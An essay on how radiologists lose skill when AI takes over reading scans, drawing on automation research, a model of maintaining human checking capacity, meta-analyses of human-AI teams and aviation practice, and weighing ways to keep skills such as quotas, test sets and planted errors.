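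Watching for rare faults is hard even for a skilled operator. Bainbridge cited experiments in which highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happened. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A radiologist can similarly sign a draft report without taking it in.

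Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. She also thought that automatic systems should fail obviously. Radiology AI's failures are often not obvious, because it gives the same result, "no nodule", whether it has missed a nodule or the lung is healthy.

A radiologist who is less accurate than an AI overall can still catch some of its misses, as long as the two tend to make different mistakes. This makes one of Bainbridge's arguments too strong for radiology. She wrote that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, a human who has to approve them has an "impossible task". She also argued mostly from examples and other people's experiments, and did not estimate how much skill an organisation needs to keep.

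### A model of checking capacity

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine what happens when an automated checker stops working. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their example is a software company whose staff review code changes with the checker's help. A radiology equivalent would be a department in which AI drafts reports, a second program checks the drafts against the images, and radiologists review them.

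It rests on these assumptions:

- Staff detect errors by combining the evidence anyone could see without special training, their own expertise, and the checker's output. The three are independent, so they add up.
- Staff wrongly flag 5% of the drafts that contain no error.
- Expertise shrinks by 15% in each period unless practice or training replaces it. Both cost money, and new learning counts from the next period.
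- The checker is out of action for 20% of the time, in long spells rather than short ones, and everyone knows when it is.
- The organisation bears the full cost of undetected errors, foresees the loss of skill, and chooses the cheapest combination of upkeep and errors.

Under the last assumption, the organisation in the model loses skill only by choosing not to maintain it, not through complacency.

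The model measures evidence with d′, a standard index of how well someone can tell cases with an error from cases without one. The squares of the index add up:

d′² = baseline + expertise + checker

share of errors detected = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 1.645 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate. The baseline is 0.25, so if the checker is down and the staff have no expertise, d′ is 0.5 and they detect 12.6% of errors. Expertise of 2.46 raises detection to 50%. When a very good checker adds 16 to the sum, the same expertise raises detection only from 99.1% to 99.6%. The better the checker, the less the organisation gains from staff expertise while the checker works, so it pays for less practice.

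Gan and Gan calculated how this would affect three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. In their calculation, the checker works for a long time and then breaks down.

| Checker | Routine practice kept | Errors detected with the checker | As it fails | One period later | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
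| Good | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Very good | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the very good checker does best until the breakdown and then does by far the worst. It starts retraining immediately, but after ten periods it still detects fewer errors than the organisation with the weak checker did on the first day.

The very good checker is still a better choice than the weak one. Averaged over working and broken spells, the organisation with the very good checker misses 8.8% of errors, and the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%. Gan and Gan also calculated the cost of requiring that staff can always detect at least half of the errors without the checker. This requirement raises the costs of the organisation with the very good checker by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period in the model's units. That is still a third less than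 the 1.203 that the organisation with the good checker spends. In the model, then, an organisation should use the better AI and accept the cost of keeping its staff in practice.

An organisation that bears only part of the harm from errors has less reason to maintain its expertise. With the good checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm keeps so little expertise that it detects 23% of errors when the checker fails, instead of 50%. A hospital could be in this position if patients bear most of the harm from a missed cancer.

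### How much skill to hold in reserve

The same formula gives the expertise a department needs to meet a target. To detect 90% of errors without the checker, at a 5% false-alarm rate, d′ has to be 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93. Squaring that and subtracting the baseline gives a required expertise of 8.31, more than three times the 2.46 that the organisation with the good checker has. If the department accepts a 20% false-alarm rate while the checker is down, it needs only 4.26. In radiology, the higher rate would mean sending many more healthy patients for further tests.

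A radiology department also needs enough spare skill to cover its losses until new training takes effect. Gan and Gan give an example in which staff lose 10% of their skill per period and training takes four periods to have any effect. A department that starts with exactly the skill it needs has 90% of that amount after one period, 81% after two and 73% after three. To have enough throughout, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 1.37, times the required amount. If new radiologists took five years to train and the department lost 10% of its skill a year, it would have to start with 1 ÷ 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 1.52, times the required amount. Hiring qualified radiologists would reduce the spare skill needed, but that is difficult when every hospital is short of them.

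The model's numbers are all illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for a radiology department. The rate of skill loss matters most, but the colonoscopy studies do not settle whether experienced doctors lose skill at all. The model also leaves out automation bias. Its main result may not hold if a better tool makes expertise more valuable, for example by showing a radiologist details that only an expert can interpret.

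If the permitted false-alarm rate is below about 2.3%, the result is certain only if the checker can also detect at least half of the errors without expert help. This applies to breast screening, where only 1.5% of healthy women in the MASAI trial received a false alarm, but good mammography AI probably meets the detection requirement.

### If the AI is reliable enough

A sufficiently accurate AI would make the skill unnecessary, at least on average. In the 100-nodule example, the AI and a practised radiologist together missed four. An AI that missed only three by itself would do better, even if nobody checked its work. If radiologists initially catch 60% of the AI's misses, losing that skill can cancel out a reduction in those misses by a factor of up to 2.5 (1 ÷ 0.4). If the AI's misses fall by more than that, patients benefit however much skill radiologists lose.

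An average can obscure periods when the AI misses far more than usual. For example, a hospital's patients might have 100 nodules a month, of which the AI normally misses one. Of the 12 it misses in a year, practised radiologists who catch 60% would let about five through, and unpractised ones who catch 20% would let through about ten. If a scanner upgrade then made the AI miss 30 in one month before anyone identified the cause, practised radiologists would let 12 through and unpractised ones 24. Practised radiologists would therefore catch 12 more nodules than unpractised ones in that month, compared with about five more in a whole normal year.

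This comparison is rough, because an AI that suddenly misses 30% of nodules will miss some obvious ones, which even an unpractised radiologist might notice. The comparison also depends on how often such months occur. Upgrades to mammography machines and nodule software have caused such changes, but no good figures exist on how often this happens.

The same error can also occur at many hospitals at once. If 100 hospitals use the same software and all receive a faulty update, the 12 extra nodules missed at each hospital in a month add up to 1,200. Radiologists make mistakes too, but radiologists at different hospitals do not all start missing the same kind of nodule on the same day. Sparrow and Hatherley warn that AI could make healthcare more fragile by introducing such single points of failure.

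Unlike drift, an outage is known to everyone, so the hospital can respond. Bainbridge pointed out that when shutting down is simple and cheap, it is the obvious response to a failure, but that a pilot can't shut down an aircraft in the air. Similarly, a breast screening programme could postpone reading for a week without much harm, but an emergency department could not postpone its head CTs. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it can safely delay the decision, suspend the service or get independent experts in time. Another hospital could read the scans, unless it depends on the same software and has lost it too.

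The argument from reliability therefore holds for tasks where the AI is accurate, its failures are obvious and the work can wait. It is weakest for urgent tasks where failures are hard to notice. It also depends on the hospital knowing how reliable its AI is, and for most findings the hospital can learn this only by having radiologists read a sample of scans without the AI.

### Skills that medicine has already dropped

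Medicine has abandoned skills in the past. Before CT, doctors examined the brain with pneumoencephalography, a painful procedure in which they drained the fluid around the brain, replaced it with air and took X-rays. Hardly any radiologist could interpret those images today, but patients are better off because nobody has to undergo the procedure.

However, a radiologist can notice a mistake on a CT scan without understanding air studies. When AI reads the CT, she stops practicing the skill she needs to check the AI. Blood cell counting is a closer comparison. Laboratory staff once counted the cells under a microscope, and machines now do it. Laboratories still examine unusual samples by eye, so some staff have to keep the old skill, but far fewer than before.

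A hospital can safely drop a skill if it has another way to find errors in the method that replaces it. Software that measures nodules might meet this condition if a medical physicist can test it on plastic models containing nodules of known size. The test would not show whether the software correctly outlines a real nodule with blurred edges, so the hospital would still need a few people who can measure nodules by hand.

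### The JAMA case for removing the human

The most radical objection is that hospitals should stop asking doctors to check AI. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who tries to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. Ezekiel Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House health adviser. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), one co-author runs the healthcare company Curai Health, and another has investments in Curai Health and OpenAI.

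*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows both effects. An AI and its users each had to identify birds in photographs and detect fake hotel reviews.

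| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI. If so, deskilling would make radiologists worse both at finding the AI's errors and at recognising when it is right.

The formula at the start leaves out that second kind of harm. A fuller version adds the correct results that the human wrongly overrules:

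errors that reach the patient = AI errors × (1 − catch rate) + correct AI results × wrong-overrule rate

In the last row of the nodule table, the AI finds 95 nodules and misses five, and the radiologist catches one of the five. If she also wrongly dismisses 2% of the 95 as false marks, she loses about two. Together they miss six nodules, one more than the AI would have missed alone. A check by an unpractised radiologist can therefore be worse than no check. If she caught 60% of the AI's misses, she would save three nodules and lose two, so the check would be worth having.

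Emanuel and colleagues argue that deskilling strengthens the case for autonomous AI, because it widens the gap between doctors and AI. Gan and Gan see it as a reason to pay for maintaining doctors' skills. Both positions are compatible with the arithmetic, since a hospital whose doctors catch few AI errors can either raise the catch rate or stop relying on their checks. Either option is better than continuing to pay for checks that do not work.

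The meta-analysis gives the JAMA argument only limited support. Its experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and many of the participants were students or online workers. On average, people with AI still did much better than people alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results provide little evidence about other ways to divide the work. An experiment also uses one AI on a fixed set of cases, so it does not cover events such as a scanner upgrade or an outage, when a hospital might want humans in reserve.

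The same applies to chess, another of the article's examples. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 computers alone were better than the best teams of humans and computers. But chess differs from radiology in that its rules stay the same when the equipment changes, and players learn the result within hours.

It is also unclear whether AI is consistently better in radiology. The article bases its claim on gathering information from patients, diagnosis, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease, but not on reading scans. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports a test that scored 16 AI models on 200 radiology cases and deducted points for confident mistakes. Radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000 and the highest-scoring model scored 758, although the most accurate model nearly matched the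 radiologists when only correct answers counted.

The models trained specifically for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong. Software built for a single task may do better at that task. In the Copenhagen study, ChestLink flagged a larger share of the abnormal chest X-rays than the radiologists did in their reports, so the article's premise may already hold for detecting abnormal chest X-rays.

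Physicians have mostly responded with other arguments. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the head of the American Medical Association told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop because healthcare is about people. Robert Wachter, whose book on AI in medicine the article criticises, agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when someone has already assembled the facts of a case, and that doctors may hinder it. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he objects that the argument neglects what physicians offer beyond diagnosing and choosing treatments. This objection matters less for a radiologist reading screening mammograms than for a family doctor.

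Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered Wachter with a study of 461 real online consultations, in which physicians recommended worse treatment than the AI did, even though they could see its advice. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study for covering only simple complaints. Even for these complaints, the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases, so somebody still has to be able to treat those patients.

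Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California San Francisco, wants to know whether patients get better with AI. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. In radiology, the MASAI trial followed patients for two years, but a radiologist read every mammogram. The case for removing the radiologist would be much stronger after a similar trial in which the AI cleared some mammograms alone.

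### Using a second AI as the checker

A hospital could have a second AI do the check instead of a radiologist, since an AI does not tire or forget. In the nodule example, the first AI misses ten of 100. A second AI that also misses 10% of nodules would catch nine of those ten if its mistakes were independent of the first AI's. One nodule would then be missed, compared with four when a practised radiologist does the check.

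The two AIs probably make related mistakes, however, especially if the radiologists who labelled their training scans overlooked the same faint nodules. If the second AI also misses five of the ten nodules the first missed, five get through. That is more than the four that get through with a practised radiologist, but fewer than the seven that get through after radiologists lose skill. A second AI may therefore be the better checker for a hospital whose radiologists have already lost the skill.

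Gan and Gan describe a test for overlap between two sources of evidence. If the sources are independent, the squares of their d′ scores should add up to the square of their combined d′. Suppose the squared score is 2.71 for radiologists alone and 6.25 for the AI alone on the same cases. Together they should reach 8.96. If they reach only 7, either they make some of the same errors or the radiologists are deferring to the AI when they should not. A hospital could test two AI products in the same way, but it would need cases whose correct answers came from neither product.

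A second AI also cannot help if it fails for the same reason as the first. A network outage would stop both, and a new scanner might cause errors in both. Buying products from different companies reduces this risk but does not remove it.

A good second AI will also reduce human practice, as in Gan and Gan's model. The hospital would be safer on most days but at greater risk when both systems failed.

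### Which skills a hospital could let lapse

Whether a hospital should pay to keep a skill depends mainly on whether the work can wait during an outage and whether someone else would notice an error in time, both of which vary by task.

| Task | Can the work wait? | Would someone else notice an AI error in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Grading spinal stenosis | Usually | Usually, because the surgeon examines the patient and the scan before operating |
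| Reading screening mammograms | For a few weeks | Often not, because a missed tumour may cause no symptoms for years |
| Finding bleeding on head CTs | No | Perhaps, if the patient gets worse, but this may be too late |

There is a good case for letting skill in grading stenosis lapse, provided that surgeons keep looking at the scans themselves. Some people must still be able to read mammograms unaided, but a region could concentrate that skill in a small group who audit the AI, settle disagreements and work through the backlog after an outage. The group would have to be large enough to clear the backlog within the weeks that patients can safely wait. Every hospital that takes emergencies needs people who can read head CTs unaided, because whoever is on call overnight has to be able to find a bleed without the AI.

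## Ways to keep a skill after AI takes over the task

Once AI takes over a task, radiologists no longer practice it in their ordinary work. A hospital that wants them to keep the skill has to schedule and pay for practice.

### Returning some scans to radiologists

The most direct method is a quota. The department's software sends radiologists a random share of the scans that AI has taken over, and they read these scans without seeing the AI's results.

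Suppose that AI takes over 10,000 examinations a year that used to take radiologists two minutes each, which saves about 333 hours. The department gives a random 5% back to its ten radiologists. These 500 readings take about 17 hours in total and give each radiologist 50 scans a year. If 2% of patients have the disease, each radiologist will see one abnormal scan a year on average, and more than a third will see none (0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.36).

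Reading 50 scans a year should help radiologists stay familiar with normal images, but they would hardly practise finding disease. A bigger quota does not solve this, because each radiologist would have to read 1,000 scans to see 20 abnormal ones, and ten radiologists would then be reading all 10,000 again.

The department could instead use the AI's results to choose the scans. An AI with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% would flag 1,160 of the 10,000, including 180 of the 200 abnormal ones. A shuffled mix of 250 flagged and 250 unflagged scans would contain about 39 abnormal ones, so each radiologist would see about four for the same 17 hours. But the AI would already have found almost all of these, so radiologists would get little practice at catching the abnormalities it misses.

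Radiologists also need to know whether they were right. Using the AI's answers as feedback would risk mis-skilling, so a second radiologist would have to settle the disagreements. If radiologists wrongly flag 5% of healthy patients and the AI wrongly flags a different 10%, the two will disagree on about 15% of scans. Settling those disagreements adds two and a half hours of work a year.

The 5% is arbitrary, and the right quota could be much higher. If AI caused the decline in the Polish colonoscopy study, it did so even though the endoscopists did almost half of their procedures without it.

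### Test sets with known answers

A test set can contain far more disease than a random sample. The best-known example is PERFORMS, which began in UK breast screening in 1991. AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases* explains that every reader in the screening programme has to take part. Readers take two sets a year, each with 60 examinations. They record an opinion on each case, then see how they compare with other readers. Organisers identify readers who score far below their colleagues and may need further training.

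About 35% of the cases in a set are cancers, so two sets contain roughly 42 cancers. Readers in the programme must also read at least 5,000 real mammograms a year. At the usual detection rate of just under 8 cancers per 1,000 women, these include about 39 detected cancers. A reader therefore sees about as many cancers in four hours of test cases, at two minutes each, as in a year of screening.

The table applies this to the department with ten radiologists. The test set has 60 scans, of which 20 are abnormal.

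| Practice | Total hours a year | Scans per radiologist | Abnormal scans per radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 17 | 50 | 1 |
| Half flagged, half unflagged | 17 | 50 | 4 |
| One test set | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Random 5% and one test set | 37 | 110 | 21 |
| Every scan | 333 | 1,000 | 20 |

Reading a random 5% of cases and a test set would together take 11% of the time that AI saves. This excludes the considerable work of making the test set. In PERFORMS, for example, a mammogram counts as normal only after a biopsy or at least three years of follow-up. Few hospitals could do this for every task they give to AI, so it makes sense to share test sets.

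Scores on such tests are only loosely related to performance at work. Among 452 readers in England, the correlation between cancer detection in PERFORMS and in real screening was 0.18, so test scores explain about 3% of the differences between readers in real cancer detection. But the 56 readers who had scored far below their colleagues on at least one test set found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, compared with 7.9 for the others. PERFORMS is poor at ranking competent readers but somewhat better at identifying a group that needs attention.

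The high share of cancers in the test sets may be part of the problem. In *Correlation between screening mammography interpretive performance on a test set*, an American study, performance on sets with 15 hard-to-find cancers had a correlation of 0.46 with sensitivity in practice, while the correlations for sets with 30 cancers were close to zero. A department might therefore need sets with a lot of disease for practice and sets with less disease for measuring skill. Readers may also behave differently in a test because they know no patient will be affected.

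AuntMinnie reports that researchers have also run a commercial AI on PERFORMS sets. A department could do the same with its own software and add the cases the software misses to the practice set.

Readers in PERFORMS also read thousands of mammograms a year, so their results don't show whether such test sets can replace ordinary practice. A radiologist who reads only 60 test scans a year might still lose much of her skill.

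### Giving an opinion before the AI does

In an augmentation task, the department can require radiologists to record their opinion before they see the software's marks. They still practise the whole task, but each scan takes longer. If a scan takes 140 seconds this way and 100 seconds with the marks visible from the start, the department spends an extra 111 hours on 10,000 scans. Doing this for only every fourth scan would add 28 hours.

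The department also gets a record of what its radiologists find unaided. If their first opinions identified 90 of 100 confirmed cancers one year and 80 of 100 two years later, the department would have a reason to investigate.

The main risk is that a radiologist only glances at a scan and records "normal" because she knows the AI will check it next. Her measured detection rate would fall, but the department could not tell whether she had lost skill or stopped trying.

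Reading a scan before seeing the AI's output may preserve skill, but the argument for it is based on how people learn, since research on reading order has mostly measured accuracy rather than skill retention. The method also can't be used for replacement tasks, because the AI hasn't taken over the task if a radiologist still reads every scan first.

### Planting errors

A department could also insert old scans with deliberately wrong AI results into the worklist. For example, it could take a scan with a confirmed nodule and remove the AI's mark. After the radiologist signs the report, the software notifies her that the case was a test and deletes the report.

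Suppose ten radiologists read 10,000 scans a year with AI support, and the AI misses 20 abnormalities. Planting 50 errors would take 100 minutes of reading in total and give each radiologist five more chances to catch one. The department would also learn the radiologists' overall catch rate, which it can't easily calculate from real errors because it doesn't know about the ones everyone missed. By the formula used for audits, about 37 planted errors would be enough to detect a fall in that rate from 60% to 40%, but five per radiologist are far too few to judge individuals.

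Radiologists who expect planted errors may become too suspicious. In this example, if their catch rate rises from 40% to 60%, they find four more of the 20 real misses. But the AI also correctly clears 8,820 healthy patients, and overruling it for 1% of them would send 88 people for unnecessary follow-up. A false report could also stay in a real patient's record, or a radiologist could phone a ward about a test case.

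Airport security scanners similarly add images of fake weapons to pictures of real bags. In radiology, the experiments with wrong mammogram ratings and faulty draft reports measured how readers responded to errors, but did not test whether months of planted errors make readers better at catching real ones.

### Training without AI

Departments can switch the AI off for trainees until they can do a task alone. The supervisor can still use the AI when checking the trainee's work, so the patient can still benefit from it. The main drawback is the time this takes the supervisor.

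Qualified radiologists could work some weeks without AI, but they might miss more cancers in those weeks. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than double reading. If a programme that screens 10,000 women a year returned to double reading for four weeks, it might find about one cancer fewer. The programme could avoid most of this loss by running the AI in the background and showing radiologists its results after they had finished their own readings.

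The best argument for starting trainees without AI is that beginners can't judge its output. *AI as Teammate* cites a randomised trial in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate than they were with no explanation, and their confidence stopped matching their accuracy. The trial tested bad explanations and did not compare ways of training. A ban would be hard to enforce, at least for chatbots. In a survey cited by the same paper, 85.5% of graduate medical trainees already used AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal teaching about AI.

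### A framework for trainees

*AI as Teammate* proposes deciding task by task when each trainee may use AI. It applies SCAN, a framework that Tsim and Gutoreva (*SCAN*, 2026) designed for workers and students in general. SCAN sorts tasks into four zones, building on psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks that a learner can do with help but not alone. The radiology examples in the table are illustrative.

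| Zone | What the trainee can do | Who does or supports the task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Cannot do it even with help | AI does it | Reconstructing CT images from raw signals |
| Aid | Can do it with help | AI helps, but the trainee does the reasoning | Comparing her own list of diagnoses with the AI's |
| Complement | Can do it alone and check the result | The trainee may give it to AI and check the output | Checking the outline of a nodule that the AI measured |
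| Non-negotiable | Can do it with help | A human expert helps, without AI | Learning to search a chest CT beside a supervisor |

How much a trainee should use AI for a task changes as she learns. On her first day in an emergency department, a second-year medical student should work out the possible causes of chest pain with a human expert and no AI. A senior resident who has seen hundreds of such patients may use AI for support. A fixed AI-free year would treat all tasks alike, but a resident might be ready to use AI for collapsed lungs and not yet for nodules.

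The supervisor asks the trainee why she chose a zone, then has her reconstruct the reasoning behind the AI's output and explain how it could be wrong. A written log records what the trainee thought before, during and after using the AI. This takes more of the supervisor's time than checking a finished report.

Trainees are poor judges of their own ability, which is a serious weakness in a system where they classify tasks themselves. *AI as Teammate* cites a study of 157 first-year medical students in which 95% to 98% overestimated how well they had examined virtual patients. The supervisor therefore has to check trainees' classifications, especially at first.

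The boundary between Substitute and Non-negotiable is also unclear. In one of the paper's examples, a first-week student lets AI list the possible diagnoses because she knows too little to do it herself. A student on her first emergency shift also knows little, but must do the same task without AI. Ability alone cannot explain the difference, so someone must first decide whether the trainee will need the skill later.

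*AI as Teammate* acknowledges that the framework is untested. It proposes following medical students for three years to see whether those who classify tasks more accurately later reason better.

### Hybrid intelligence

In *Deskilling, Upskilling, and Reskilling*, Rafner, Dellermann and colleagues (2022) want designers to consider deskilling when building AI systems. They compare four ways of combining people and AI, and think one, hybrid intelligence, could be particularly suitable for managing the risk.

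Sherson, Rabecq and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Dimensional Development and Deployment Framework for Hybrid Intelligence*, define four ways to divide work between people and AI. With a human out of the loop, AI does the whole task. With a human on the loop, the process is heavily automated but a person judges the output. With a human in the loop, a person contributes judgement throughout. Hybrid intelligence is a form of human in the loop in which AI automates much of the work, the person keeps a high degree of control, and both learn from each other. Sherson and colleagues warn that an ordinary human-in-the-loop system often risks substantial deskilling when the organisation hands over tasks without thinking about the consequences.

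A hybrid system might outline a lung nodule and let the radiologist correct the outline. When the biopsy result arrived, the system would show her whether she had been right, and the developers could use her correction to improve the software. Most radiologists would welcome that feedback. The hospital would have to connect its pathology and imaging records, involve radiologists in the design, and retest the software whenever it changed.

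This would help only with scans that a radiologist opens. It could also reduce her practice over time, because an AI that learns from her corrections should need fewer of them. Rafner and colleagues claim only that the approach may help. Sherson and colleagues provide a way to describe AI systems but do not test whether any of them preserves skill.

### A small group of specialists

A region could give the remaining unaided work to a few specialists. Suppose each of 20 hospitals has ten radiologists and gives 10,000 examinations a year to AI. Five specialists could each read 5,000 of the 200,000 examinations without AI, the number that UK breast screening requires of its readers. Each specialist would see about 100 abnormal scans a year. Their reading would take 833 hours a year in total, or 12.5% of the time saved, which is slightly more than the quota and test set would take if everyone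 did them.

If the AI failed, the region would have about 800 scans to read each working day. At two minutes per scan, five specialists would each have to read for more than five hours a day, even if nobody was ill or on leave. Seven or eight specialists would be safer. The region would also need to train a replacement before each specialist retired.

The other 195 radiologists would probably lose the skill, so this is a poor solution for tasks they still have to check themselves. UK breast screening is evidence that a service can concentrate reading among people who do a lot of it, but not that a small group can take over quickly when AI fails.

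### Manual flying in aviation

Airlines have a similar problem, since pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a safety alert from the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time when conditions permit. It recommends that the captain decide case by case, considering factors such as weather, traffic and fatigue, and advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless they have scientific support.

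The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats this advice and states that it is not legally binding. But other rules require some manual training, including recovering from a stall and flying with unreliable airspeed readings. Aviation therefore combines voluntary practice on ordinary flights with required exercises, many of them in a simulator. The European regulator, EASA (2013), similarly encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, when feasible, in normal flights.

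A 5% quota for radiologists would not meet the FAA's standard, because no scientific evidence supports the figure. But letting radiologists decide how much to practice would probably work less well than letting pilots decide. A pilot still takes off and lands by hand, whereas a radiologist whose task AI has taken over gets no practice unless she asks for it, and she already has a full worklist. A provisional quota that the department adjusts based on test results seems better than none.

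The FAA's advice on testing is easier to apply to radiology. The FAA warns that well-known, repetitive exercises may not measure a pilot's true skill, and suggests adding unexpected ones, such as a long visual approach without the usual guidance. A radiology department could change its test sets often and include abnormalities that its AI was not designed to find.

The FAA wants every pilot to be fully capable of flying by hand. A similar standard would suit emergency head CTs, but not mammography, where it may be enough for a few specialists to keep the skill of reading without AI.

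None of this is evidence that the policies work. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from an aviation safety group for the Americas, cites an airline industry survey with 5,650 respondents. The results indicate that manual skills can be lost without regular practice, but a survey can't measure how much practice is enough.

### Who should pay

The 37 hours for a quota and a test set cost roughly $9,600, while the 333 hours that AI saves are worth about $87,000. These figures assume the average American radiologist's pay of $520,000 reported by Works in Progress and about 2,000 working hours a year.

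Even so, a hospital manager has little incentive to spend the money. The cost appears in every budget, but the benefit may come only when the AI fails badly. If the chance of such a failure is 10% each year, a manager who stays for four years has about a 34% chance of seeing one. The incentive is even weaker if others bear most of the harm, as in one version of Gan and Gan's model.

The hospital should probably pay for its radiologists' practice time, because the hospital keeps the savings from AI. Regulators or insurers could make this a condition of letting AI work without case-by-case checks. Shared test sets are better suited to public funding, since each hospital would otherwise wait for another to make them. Public funding also suits training, because trainees may learn at one hospital and spend their careers at another.

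AI companies could supply examples of their products' known failures, but they should not control the tests, because they might choose cases that make their software look good.

### Choosing which skills to let go

A hospital that tried to preserve every skill would give up much of the benefit of AI. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* describes the loss of some routine skills as normal progress. It compares AI to the calculator, which let mathematicians concentrate on harder problems, and predicts that doctors will spend more time on complex decisions, patients and overseeing AI. But the review also says that overseeing AI requires deep medical knowledge. A department therefore has to find out which routine skills that knowledge depends on before it stops maintaining any of them.

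According to *AI as Teammate*, surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread never learned to operate without it because they do not need to. But surgeons sometimes have to switch to an open operation when a keyhole one goes wrong, so somebody in the room must know how to perform it.

The FAA treats manual flight as the foundation for other technical flying skills. Searching an unmarked image may be the closest equivalent in radiology, because radiologists need this skill to audit AI, investigate a missed cancer or keep working during an outage. Measuring nodules seems less fundamental, but it may help radiologists learn to interpret them.

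Hospitals could test whether measuring nodules by hand helps radiologists stay good at interpreting them. Forty radiologists could interpret a set of nodules unaided, and then half of them could leave measurement to AI for a year while the other half continued by hand. If both groups did equally well on a second set, most radiologists could probably stop measuring. If the AI group got clearly worse at interpretation, hospitals would have reason to return some measurements to radiologists. Trainees would need a separate trial, because measuring might matter while someone is learning to interpret nodules and make no difference afterwards.

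The time needed to relearn a skill also matters. An experienced radiologist could probably relearn how to measure a nodule in a few days, so a hospital that let this skill lapse by mistake could recover it. Learning to find cancers on mammograms may take thousands of examinations, so a hospital that discovered it needed this skill during an AI failure could not rebuild it in time.
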